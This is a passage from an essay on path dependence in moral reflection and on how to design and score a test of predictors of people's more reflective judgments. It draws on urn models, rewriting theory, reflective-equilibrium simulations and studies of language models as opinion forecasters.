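| Chose the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

After training, order effects on the model's verdicts fell by half. But the model was just as likely as before to take the narrator's side, slightly more willing to accept a user's framing, and slightly worse at interpreting fables. The improvement also didn't extend to how the model compared arguments. When it was given pairs written by people, reversing their order changed its preference in about 30% of pairs before training and 38.5% afterward.

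Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples reduced changes of verdict even further, to 2.1%, but also made it accept the user's framing in 29% of cases. A low rate of order effects is therefore poor evidence of deep reflection, since Nora would show none if she chose her verdict before reading either essay.

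## When different paths of reflection end in different places

The order effects described so far appeared within minutes. They would matter little for a scale of depth if they disappeared after another week of thought. Suppose the two groups that read Nora's essays in opposite orders both keep reading and arguing for a year. The difference between them could disappear, persist or grow. "A year of reflection" describes a single level with one set of reference judgments only if the difference disappears.

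### Wash out, persist or grow

Page's *Path Dependence* (2006) separates such cases with simple models of coloured balls in an urn. Each ball can stand for an argument that Nora might come across next. The urn starts with one argument for eating meat and one against. Each time she draws an argument, she puts it back and adds another ball.

In Page's Balancing Process, Nora adds a ball for the side opposite the one she drew, as if hearing one side made her look for the other. In the Polya Process, she adds a ball for the same side, as if each argument led her to more of its kind. We can invent another rule to show growth. After her first draw, Nora takes every argument from whichever side is ahead and adds another like it.

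The table compares people whose first argument was for eating meat with people whose first was against it. It gives the size of the gap between the two groups' average shares of balls on the "for" side.

| Rule | After 1 argument | After 10 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the opposite side (Balancing Process) | 33 points | 1.5 points | 0.02 points |
| Add the same side (Polya Process) | 33 points | 33 points | 33 points |
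| Draw only from the side that is ahead | 33 points | 83 points | 98 points |

After one argument, the gap is the same size under all three rules, so an experiment that stopped there could not show what would happen later. Page warns against inferring long-run effects from short-run ones. In early Stuart England, men took turns holding elected office, so the next holder of a seat depended on who had held it before, yet in the long run each man held it about equally often. Similarly, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the first trolley case influenced people's next judgment, but this doesn't show that it would influence their eventual judgments.

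The Ergodic Theorem gives conditions under which a process's early history stops mattering. As Page explains it, the process must have a finite number of states that determine what happens next, the rules for moving between states must not change, and it must be possible to get from any state to any other. The process then has only one long-run distribution of outcomes.

Reflection could easily break these conditions. Learning changes how people respond to later arguments, and someone who has understood an argument may never return to the state they were in before hearing it. Even if the conditions hold, there may be so many states that the process would take longer than a lifetime to settle. But Page also points out that it is hard to show that a state can't be reached, because that means ruling out every route to it. People do forget arguments and abandon convictions, so researchers can't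 assume that early differences last, either.

### A tree of sequences

Three arguments can form eight sets but 16 sequences: one with no arguments, three with one, six with two and six with all three. Nora's twelve arguments can form 4,096 sets and about 1.3 billion sequences.

We can draw the sequences as a tree. The root is a person who has heard none of the arguments, and each new argument moves them one step along a branch. Three arguments can be heard in six different orders, so six branches reach the deepest level. Everyone at that level has heard the same arguments, but people on different branches might hold different views. Depth measures how many arguments someone has heard, but not the order in which they heard them.

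If the order of arguments matters, we can also rank a smaller share of pairs by depth. One judgment is clearly deeper than another only if it lies further along the same branch, which is true of 33 of the 120 pairs of sequences, or 28%. The share was 68% when only the set of arguments mattered.

An outcome can depend on what happened earlier without depending on the order in which it happened. In the Polya Process, drawing three arguments for eating meat and one against leaves the urn in the same state whatever order they came in. Page calls this "phat dependence", an anagram of "path". If reflection worked this way, the six deepest branches would merge, and researchers could go back to comparing sets. People who had encountered different arguments would still reach different conclusions, but giving everyone the same arguments would remove that difference.

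### When branches rejoin

Computer scientists call a process confluent if its branches can always rejoin. More exactly, whenever the process can lead from one state to two others, in any number of steps, further steps can take both to a common state. In simple arithmetic, for example, we can work out (2 + 3) × (4 + 6) by starting with either bracket, and we will get 50. Updating by Bayes' rule on a fixed body of evidence is confluent too, but Hogarth and Einhorn's belief-adjustment model is not.

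Newman's lemma gives conditions that guarantee confluence. The version in *Undecidability of Confluence for Binary Length-Reducing Cycle Rewriting* (2026) applies to processes that always stop. If any two results of taking a single step from the same state can still reach a common state, then the whole process is confluent and each starting point has exactly one endpoint.

This is convenient because single steps are easier to check than whole routes. *Uniform Proofs of Order Independence for Various Strategy Elimination Procedures* uses the lemma in game theory to show that the order in which someone eliminates strategies from a game does not affect what is left. The elimination has to stop because the games are finite.

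The lemma fails without a guarantee that reflection stops. Suppose Nora wavers between leaning against eating meat and leaning towards it. From either leaning, she can settle there for good or swing to the other. If she swings, she can still swing back and settle where she would have. But once she settles against meat or in favour of it, she stays there, so the two paths never rejoin and her final view depends on when she stops wavering.

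Human reflection has no obvious stopping point, since people keep meeting new arguments. Experimenters could test one split by giving two groups the same two arguments in opposite orders and waiting for their views to settle. They would need to repeat this throughout the tree, because finding that the groups agree at a few splits would not establish that they agree at the rest. Even knowing the exact rules might not be enough. For one family of processes that always stop, *Undecidability of Confluence for Binary Length-Reducing Cycle Rewriting* proves that no algorithm can determine in every case whether the process is confluent.

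### Simulations with random ties

In Beisbart and colleagues' model of reflective equilibrium, reflection always stops, but it can take different paths because ties are broken at random. Freivogel's *Virtuously Circular* (2023) examines whether people who reason this way would converge. Its simulations used 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments about seven sentences, with two random starting points for each set, for a total of 26,000 set-ups.

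Freivogel counted only "full" equilibria, which have the highest possible score and a theory that implies exactly what the person is committed to.

| Outcome | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Set-ups that reached at least one full equilibrium | 13,621 of 26,000 | 52% |
| Of these, set-ups that reached only one | 10,440 of 13,621 | 77% |
| Pairs of starting points that reached the same full equilibrium, when each led to only one | 648 of 2,444 | 27% |

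The 77% figure measures path dependence, since each set-up has a single starting point. In the remaining 23%, random tie-breaking alone could lead the same person to different full equilibria. The 27% figure measures whether people with different initial views end up agreeing.

Reflection brought people with different starting points closer together. Only 7% of pairs started with compatible views, meaning views that one person could hold together without contradiction, but 31% of the final pairs were compatible. But 17% of the pairs that started out compatible became incompatible. In these cases, any theory that fitted both people's commitments was unattractively complicated, so each person chose a simpler theory, and the simpler theories conflicted.

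In another set of simulations, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. Typically, about 870 of the starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different ones. Most branches therefore merged with others, but they never all merged into one.

These figures probably understate path dependence in people. The model compares all its options at once, so the same person can take different paths only when options tie. It also covers just seven sentences. Freivogel notes that one detailed application of reflective equilibrium, to a principle about precaution, involved more than a hundred elements, which would leave far more room for ties. On the other hand, the simulated people never talk to one another, and real people might reconsider after discovering a disagreement. The model also uses only deductive arguments, so it can't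 represent evidence that makes a view more likely without proving it.

### Simulations with one case at a time

Philosophers often meet cases one by one and adjust their principles as they go. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) model this process in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*. In their model, a case is a list of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, the share of features on which another case may differ from the central one and still fall under the principle.

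Ten simulated people sort cases into those they accept and those they reject. Some cases come with an intuition about where they belong. If the intuition conflicts with the principle, the person can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the tolerance or change the central case.

Suppose two people both have YYYN as their central case and allow one mismatch. They meet NYYY, which differs on two features, but their intuition is to accept it. One changes the central case to NYYN and the other changes it to YYYY. The changes are equally small, and both bring the new case under the principle. But if they later meet NNYN, the person with NYYN will accept it and the person with YYYY will reject it, unless an intuition overrides the principle.

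When the ten people started with different principles, they usually ended with nearly ten different equilibria. Starting with the same principle helped, but the number of equilibria rose as more cases came with intuitions, because every conflict was another chance to choose differently. To converge well, the group's members had to start with the same principle, meet the cases in the same order, agree on which features mattered most, have the same proportion of intuitive cases, and nearly always resolve conflicts in the same way.

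Even then, a little randomness in how people resolved conflicts could make them diverge, and meeting cases in different orders made them diverge more. The model gives some reason to worry that small early differences could grow. But convergence wasn't always a good sign. People who usually changed their tolerance agreed more often than those who usually changed their central case, yet some of them lowered their tolerance so far that they accepted no cases at all.

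Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose simplifications that guarantee each person an equilibrium, and argue that real people would find it no easier to agree. Their argument is doubtful for one simplification, which prevents people in the model from revisiting a case they have already accepted or rejected. Early differences therefore have less chance to disappear. Each person also has only one principle, and they never discuss their views. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people who shared information would converge faster, and give the example of courts, where judges have to keep their rulings consistent with earlier decisions.

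Path dependence is more common in one model than in the other, largely because the models differ in how much a person can consider at once. Nora is more like someone who considers cases one at a time, but she can also change her mind about old ones. Neither model uses data from real people, so the simulations show how reflection could branch but not how often it does.

### Is there one answer to what someone would value?

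If the branches don't rejoin, there may be no single fact about what Nora would think after ideal reflection. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, raises this problem for the view that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of them would value. We can set out the argument in four premises and a conclusion:

1. People do not have a settled set of values that someone could simply look up.
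2. There is no independent truth about value against which to check the results of idealization.
3. Different reasonable ways of idealizing a person would lead to different values.
4. Nothing makes one of these ways the right one.
5. Therefore, there is no single answer to what the person's idealized values are.

The premise about settled values rests on a contrast with an imaginary robot that has the goal "maximize paperclips" stored in its memory. Making the robot smarter need not change that goal. But a person's desires, habits and intuitions conflict with each other, so idealization has to settle what the person values.

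Moral realists, who believe that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, would reject the premise about independent truth. They would say that if two branches end in contradictory views, at least one is mistaken. On this view there can still be a right answer, but the scale still fails, because two judgments could be equally deep and only one of them true.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that different methods of reflection give different results. There are many ways to give a person all the relevant facts, because they could learn them in different orders. The facts also don't determine how much weight to give a simple principle when it conflicts with a strong intuition. Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods, would turn them into an egoist. They might call this effect brainwashing before reading the novel,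 but they would call it insight afterward. It is unclear whether ideal reflection includes reading the novel.

Carlsmith acknowledges in a comment under the essay that whether real people's reflection diverges in this way is an empirical question. He guesses that the results would be fairly sensitive to where people start. The simulations make this guess more plausible, but people's reflection could still converge.

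Letting Nora decide how to idealize herself may not avoid the last premise, because she may be torn about that too, and her answer could depend on what she had for breakfast or which books she had read. Asking an idealized Nora instead is circular, since we would first have to decide how to idealize her. It also isn't enough for a procedure to leave people approving of it, because successful brainwashing could do the same.

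### Living with several endpoints

One reply is to accept a range of endpoints. A range can rule out some values even if it doesn't select one, just as some people are clearly bald even though "bald" has no exact boundary. Carlsmith expects that hardly any plausible version of a person would devote their life to eating bricks, however much those versions differed on other things. A researcher would then check whether a prediction falls within the range, which is an easy test to pass if the range is wide.

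A stricter approach keeps only what all the endpoints share. Yudkowsky's AI would act on that overlap, and leave options open where people's wishes depend on decisions that humanity has not yet made. But the overlap may be small. In Freivogel's simulations with every possible starting point, each sentence was accepted in some full equilibrium and rejected in another, so the equilibria had no sentence in common. Some overlap is more likely for one person with one starting point. Only 8 of 30,879 such set-ups had endpoints that disagreed about every sentence.

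Carlsmith prefers to let people choose. On this view, Nora's possible future selves are advisers she can trust to different degrees, and none has authority over her unless she grants it. She can even reject a self that all her preferred procedures would produce. A commenter on the essay suggested that people could improve themselves in small steps, with each version approving the next, and Carlsmith thought it reasonable to defer to this version of idealization.

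Letting people choose respects their control over their own values, but it makes prediction harder. A predictor might be wrong about which route Nora would choose. People who choose different routes will also differ in temperament as well as in what they have read. A researcher could still ask for a conditional prediction, such as what Nora would think if she chose to read the case against meat first.

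### What order remains

Even when the outcome of reflection depends on the path taken, judgments along a single path can still be ordered by depth. Nora's judgment after a third essay has more reflection behind it than her judgment after the second, whether or not another path would have led her to a different judgment. Researchers can compare early and late judgments on her path, as long as they specify the path and don't treat its endpoint as the view that any equally long reflection would produce.

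They can also replace the single reference judgment at each depth with a distribution of judgments, by assigning people to routes at random and recording how many hold each view at each level. *Confluence in Probabilistic Rewriting* (2017) offers a formal counterpart, in which confluence requires probability distributions, not individual outcomes, to converge again. Nora and her brother could then disagree forever without causing a problem, as long as groups on different routes ended up with the same mix of opinions.

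If the groups ended up with different mixes of views, researchers could still describe the whole population, but they would have to state how they chose the routes. Suppose that after reading three essays, 70% of people who began with the one about suffering oppose eating meat, compared with 40% of those who began with either of the others. Overall opposition is 70% if everyone begins with the suffering essay, but 50% if researchers use all six orders equally often, because only a third of people then begin with that essay.

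The overall figure could stay at 50% whether the routes drew together, stayed 30 points apart or moved further apart, so researchers also need to record the results for each route. They can't test all 1.3 billion sequences of Nora's twelve arguments, so any distribution they report will describe only the routes they sampled.

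## How an extrapolation test could be run

Each experiment described so far has a part of an extrapolation test, such as repeated judgments, nested levels or randomized order. Researchers could combine these parts in one study, using routes they choose and record.

### A programme with five levels

Suppose researchers recruit 600 people to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about the treatment of animals, such as whether to ban factory farms. Their first answers are level 1. They then complete four weekly rounds. In each round, they read two essays, one on each side, and discuss them for an hour in a small group. They then write down a principle that fits their answers and answer the 20 questions again. The answers from these rounds are levels 2 to 5.

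Every round contains the same activities, so the last step resembles the steps the predictor has already seen, unlike in the Shin-Kori poll, where the last stage was the first to include discussion. The levels are nested, so their order is not in dispute, but the researchers still have to test most of the other conditions for a scale.

The four packets cover animal suffering (A), farmers' livelihoods (B), climate (C) and health (D). Four groups of 150 people read them in the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, so each packet appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. The groups have read different packets at level 3 but the same four by level 5, so any difference beyond chance at level 5 comes from the order and from the discussions it led to.

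People also change their answers without any programme. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over three to five sessions within about two weeks. On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often on the harder choices. The test therefore needs a control group that answers the same surveys on the same dates but reads and talks about something unrelated, such as city planning. Some participants should also skip the middle surveys, in case answering repeatedly makes people stick to their earlier answers.

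The researchers train the predictor to predict each person's level 2 answers from level 1, level 3 from the first two levels, and level 4 from the first three. They then give it the answers from levels 1 to 4 and score its predictions for level 5. The training data must not include anyone's level 5 answers, whereas Evans and colleagues always included some slow judgments in theirs. In a harder version, training stops at level 3 and the researchers test predictions for levels 4 and 5, to see whether errors grow with distance from the training levels.

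### What the predictor has to beat

The simplest baseline predicts that each person will keep their level 4 answer. It did well on the Shin-Kori panel, where most people who arrived with an opinion kept it.

Another baseline extends the trend with a straight line. If opposition to factory farms went from 40% to 46%, 53% and 58% over the first four levels, the best-fitting line gives 64.5% at level 5. This treats the levels as equally spaced, which is acceptable for a baseline because using one doesn't imply that the levels are equally far apart in depth. The line can still be less accurate than assuming no change. If opposition levels off at 61%, the line misses by 3.5 points and repeating the level 4 figure misses by 3.

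Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, found something similar over much longer periods. They trained language models on texts from each of nine centuries to stand in for the people of the time, then tested ways of predicting the next century's values. Linear extrapolation was never the best method. Sometimes following the latest values worked best, and sometimes a more complex extrapolation did. They call the results exploratory and say the models reflected historical trends only to a limited extent.

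The last baseline is the model's own opinion. Suppose the predictor is a language model that supports banning factory farms when asked for its own view, and participants also move towards supporting a ban. The model would then look like a good predictor of reflection even if it only predicted that people would come to agree with it. The test should therefore include questions on which people move away from the model's opinion.

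A baseline that predicts no change is harder to beat than it sounds. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) tested five models on America in One Room, a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 voters. For each participant, the models received a description and answered as that person, before and after reading a balanced briefing. The table covers five questions about the opposing party, most of which measure hostility, on a scale from 0 to 10. The last column is calculated from the paper's results.

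| | Average change | Distance from the real change |
|---|---|---|
| Real participants | −0.21 | – |
| Assuming no change | 0 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.50 | 0.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −1.04 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.36 | 1.15 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.42 | 1.21 |

No model was more accurate than simply assuming that people's views would not change, and the one that came closest hardly shifted. When Wali and Tayyab replaced the briefing with articles on subjects such as pasta and chess, GPT-5.1 and Gemini both shifted by −0.75, more than three times as far as people did after real deliberation. A predictor should therefore also be tested on the control group, where it should predict little change. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, which only read a briefing, while the participants also met each other and questioned experts. The models also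 weren't trained on how people's views had changed at earlier stages.

### Scoring only what changed

If few people change their minds in the last round, a predictor can be right nearly all the time without predicting anything about reflection. Researchers who model land use have the same difficulty, because most fields on a map are still fields ten years later. One of their measures, the "figure of merit", leaves out everything that stayed the same and was correctly predicted to do so. The documentation for GRASS, a mapping program, gives the formula, which works equally well for judgments:

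Changed-judgment score = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A hit is a change the predictor correctly predicted, a miss is a change it failed to predict, and a false alarm is a predicted change that didn't happen. If there are more than two possible answers, predicting a change but getting the new answer wrong should also count as an error.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 judgments change between levels 4 and 5.

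| Predictor | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Changed-judgment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts a change | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 0% |
| Always predicts a change | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% | 10% |
| Trained predictor | 40 | 60 | 80 | 86% | 22% |

The trained predictor is less accurate than the one that never predicts a change, but it correctly identifies 40 of the 100 people who changed their answer. Its score is 40 divided by 180, or 22%. Predicting that every answer will change scores 10%, so the trained predictor's score should be compared with 10% rather than zero.

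The control group shows how high a score is realistic. Suppose 60 of its 1,000 answers change between the same two surveys. Then perhaps only 40 of the 100 changes in the main group come from the programme. A predictor that found exactly those 40 and predicted no others would score 40 / (40 + 60), or 40%, so a score of 22% should be compared with 40% rather than 100%. The 40% is a rough guide, since reflection might also make people less erratic. Some of the other 60 changes may be predictable too, because people who are torn are more likely to switch. If the predictor predicts as many changes in the control group as in the main group, it has probably learned to identify people who waver rather than the effects of reflection.

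Low scores are common even in established fields. *Comparing the input, output, and validation maps for several models* (Pontius, Boersma and colleagues, 2008) covers 13 applications of land-change models, and 12 of them had more error than correctly predicted change. The figure of merit tended to be higher where more land had changed, so researchers should compare predictors on the same set of questions rather than across topics.

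Predicting who will change their mind also seems hard. *Change My View?* (Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia, 2026) used debates from an online forum where people post an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. Two Llama 3.1 models read part of each discussion and estimated the chance of an acknowledgement. Even after the researchers rescaled the estimates using some of the data, both models did slightly worse than a forecast based on how often people changed their minds overall. Newer models may do better.

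### Comparing levels with sequences

Before scoring any predictor, the researchers have to check that level 5 has one set of reference judgments. They can compare how much opinion differs between levels with how much it differs between sequences at the same level. The table gives invented percentages of people who oppose factory farms and ignores chance variation.

| Sequence | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
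|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale passes** | | | | | |
| ABDC | 40 | 50 | 54 | 59 | 62 |
| BCAD | 40 | 44 | 52 | 58 | 61 |
| CDBA | 41 | 43 | 51 | 56 | 60 |
| DACB | 39 | 47 | 55 | 59 | 61 |
| **Scale fails** | | | | | |
| ABDC | 40 | 56 | 66 | 74 | 79 |
| BCAD | 40 | 44 | 52 | 57 | 60 |
| CDBA | 41 | 38 | 41 | 43 | 44 |
| DACB | 39 | 46 | 53 | 58 | 61 |
| **Average in both cases** | 40 | 46 | 53 | 58 | 61 |

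We can quantify the comparison with variance, the average squared distance from the mean. In both cases, the five level averages have a mean of 51.6 and a variance of about 59. We calculate the variance between sequences at each level and average the five results, which gives 2.5 when the scale passes and 79 when it fails.

In the passing case, the level matters far more than the sequence. The sequences are 7 points apart after one packet but 2 at the end, so "level 5" describes nearly the same mix of opinion whichever packet people read first. In the failing case, the groups have read the same essays by level 5, yet they are 35 points apart. The overall figure of 61% describes two of the sequences well and the other two badly. A predictor could match that figure without being right about what reflection does to anyone in particular. The researchers could still ask for a separate prediction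 for each sequence.

Small differences between sequences are hard to rule out. With 150 people in each group, two groups with the same underlying opinion could easily differ by 11 points through chance. The researchers can estimate this variation by randomly shuffling the sequence labels many times and measuring how far apart the groups usually are. A 35-point gap would be obvious, but the step from level 4 to level 5 is only 3 points. Reliably detecting a gap that small between two sequences on one question would take about 4,000 people in each. Pooling the 20 questions would reduce that number, but by less than a factor of 20, because each person's answers are related. A realistic study could therefore detect severe path dependence but might miss a mild form that still matters for the last step.

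### What did the predictor learn?

A good score at level 5 still doesn't show what the predictor has learned. Most answers are the same at every level, so the training data contain few examples that distinguish one explanation of the changes from another. Suppose that participants who change their minds usually move towards the view more common among university graduates, and that this view also tends to have the stronger arguments. A predictor could learn either that people come to agree with graduates or that they come to accept the stronger argument, and its predictions would differ only on questions where most graduates hold the view with the weaker arguments.

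*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do in such a situation. Nine language models saw examples of a person's choices in which a value always went together with a surface feature. For instance, the person might always choose an AI assistant that avoids harm and writes formally over one that is fair and writes casually. The models then had to predict whether that person would choose a harmless, casual assistant or a fair, formal one.

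The models chose the option that matched the value only 30% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Seeing 40 examples instead of 5 made almost no difference. Explicitly telling them to follow the value raised this to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The examples fitted both explanations equally well, so following the surface feature was not strictly a mistake. Ashkinaze and colleagues describe this perfect overlap as a worst case. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and were given the examples in a prompt rather than trained on them. "Deep" values here are Frankfurt's second-order desires, which people may hold without much reflection. The result is still a warning for an extrapolation test, because it shows that a model may rely on the surface feature when the data fit both explanations.

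What a model learned earlier can also determine how it generalizes. In an experiment described on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic gave two models different documents, one linking preferences about cheese to affordability and the other linking them to pro-American values. It then trained both models on the same set of cheese preferences, and each generalized to the value in its own documents. Two predictors could likewise do equally well on levels 1 to 4 but make different predictions for level 5.

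A few training examples that separate the explanations can make a large difference. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, trained a model on documents about following a trading charter, then on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and pursuing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the team replaced 164 of the decisions with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the rate fell to 13%. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally in ordinary conversation, so asking a predictor how it makes its predictions may not reveal much.

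Researchers could therefore choose questions and essays from levels 1 to 4 that distinguish between the likely explanations. On some questions, the stronger essay should support the view less common among graduates, or the one the model rejects. Researchers should also check these examples carefully, because a few unrepresentative ones could teach the predictor the wrong pattern. This method can only distinguish between explanations that the researchers have thought of.

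### Forecasting values over calendar time

Ghenis (2026), in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?*, has already tested predictions of later moral opinions against real data, using years in place of levels. The data came from the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about subjects such as abortion and the death penalty since 1972. Ghenis gave language models the results up to a certain year, asked them to predict later ones, and compared their predictions with those of statistical methods such as extending a straight-line trend.

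The models did better than the statistical methods on historical data. In one test, GPT-3.5 predicted the 2024 results for 16 questions from data ending in 2010. Its predictions were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for a forecast of no change. But its training data ran to September 2021, so that data may have covered much of what happened after 2010.

GPT-4o provided a cleaner test, because its training data ended in October 2023, before the 2024 survey. The share of Americans who said that same-sex relations are "not wrong at all" had risen from 11% in 1973 to 62% in 2021. GPT-4o predicted 69% for 2024, but the figure fell to 55%. A forecast of no change since 2021 would have had half the error.

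Ghenis suggests that the fall may be temporary, and that part of it may come from a move from face-to-face interviews to mostly online ones. Both explanations show why calendar time is a poor substitute for reflection. Each round of the survey uses a new sample, so the 2024 results include people who were children in 2010 and leave out people who have died since. Opinion can also shift because of an election campaign, even if no one has thought harder about the question. There is therefore no reason to treat a 2024 answer as more reflective than a 2021 answer. In the staged programme, by contrast, a surprising reversal at level 5 would be the reference judgment, and a predictor that missed it would be wrong.

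For the forecasts, Ghenis held out later data and checked when each model's training ended. An extrapolation test needs the same precautions. The researchers should record the predictions before anyone sees the level 5 answers, and keep those answers unpublished until they have done so.

### How far success would reach

Suppose the scale passes the sequence check, and a predictor trained on levels 1 to 4 clearly beats every baseline at level 5. Suppose it also clearly beats them at both levels 4 and 5 when training stops at level 3, and on other topics with new participants. It would then be reasonable to give some weight to its predictions for level 6, which nobody has reached, but much less to its predictions for level 20, because generalization weakened with distance in Kordi and colleagues' experiments.

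Even for level 6, the researchers need both the predictor's record and an argument that the next round is the same kind of step as the earlier ones. The argument is fairly strong if the round consists of another two essays and another hour of discussion on the same subject, and the participants aren't exhausted. It is weaker if the essays introduce a discovery about pigs' minds, or an idea that changes what people think the question is. Yudkowsky's medium and long distances involve such changes.

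Researchers could simulate such a change by replacing the last round for some participants with something new, such as a visit to a slaughterhouse. If the predictor failed on the new round but succeeded on the ordinary one, they would know that its accuracy depended on the steps being alike. If it succeeded on both, they would have some evidence that it could remain accurate after one unfamiliar step. Centuries of reflection would probably contain many such steps, including some that nobody today could think to simulate.
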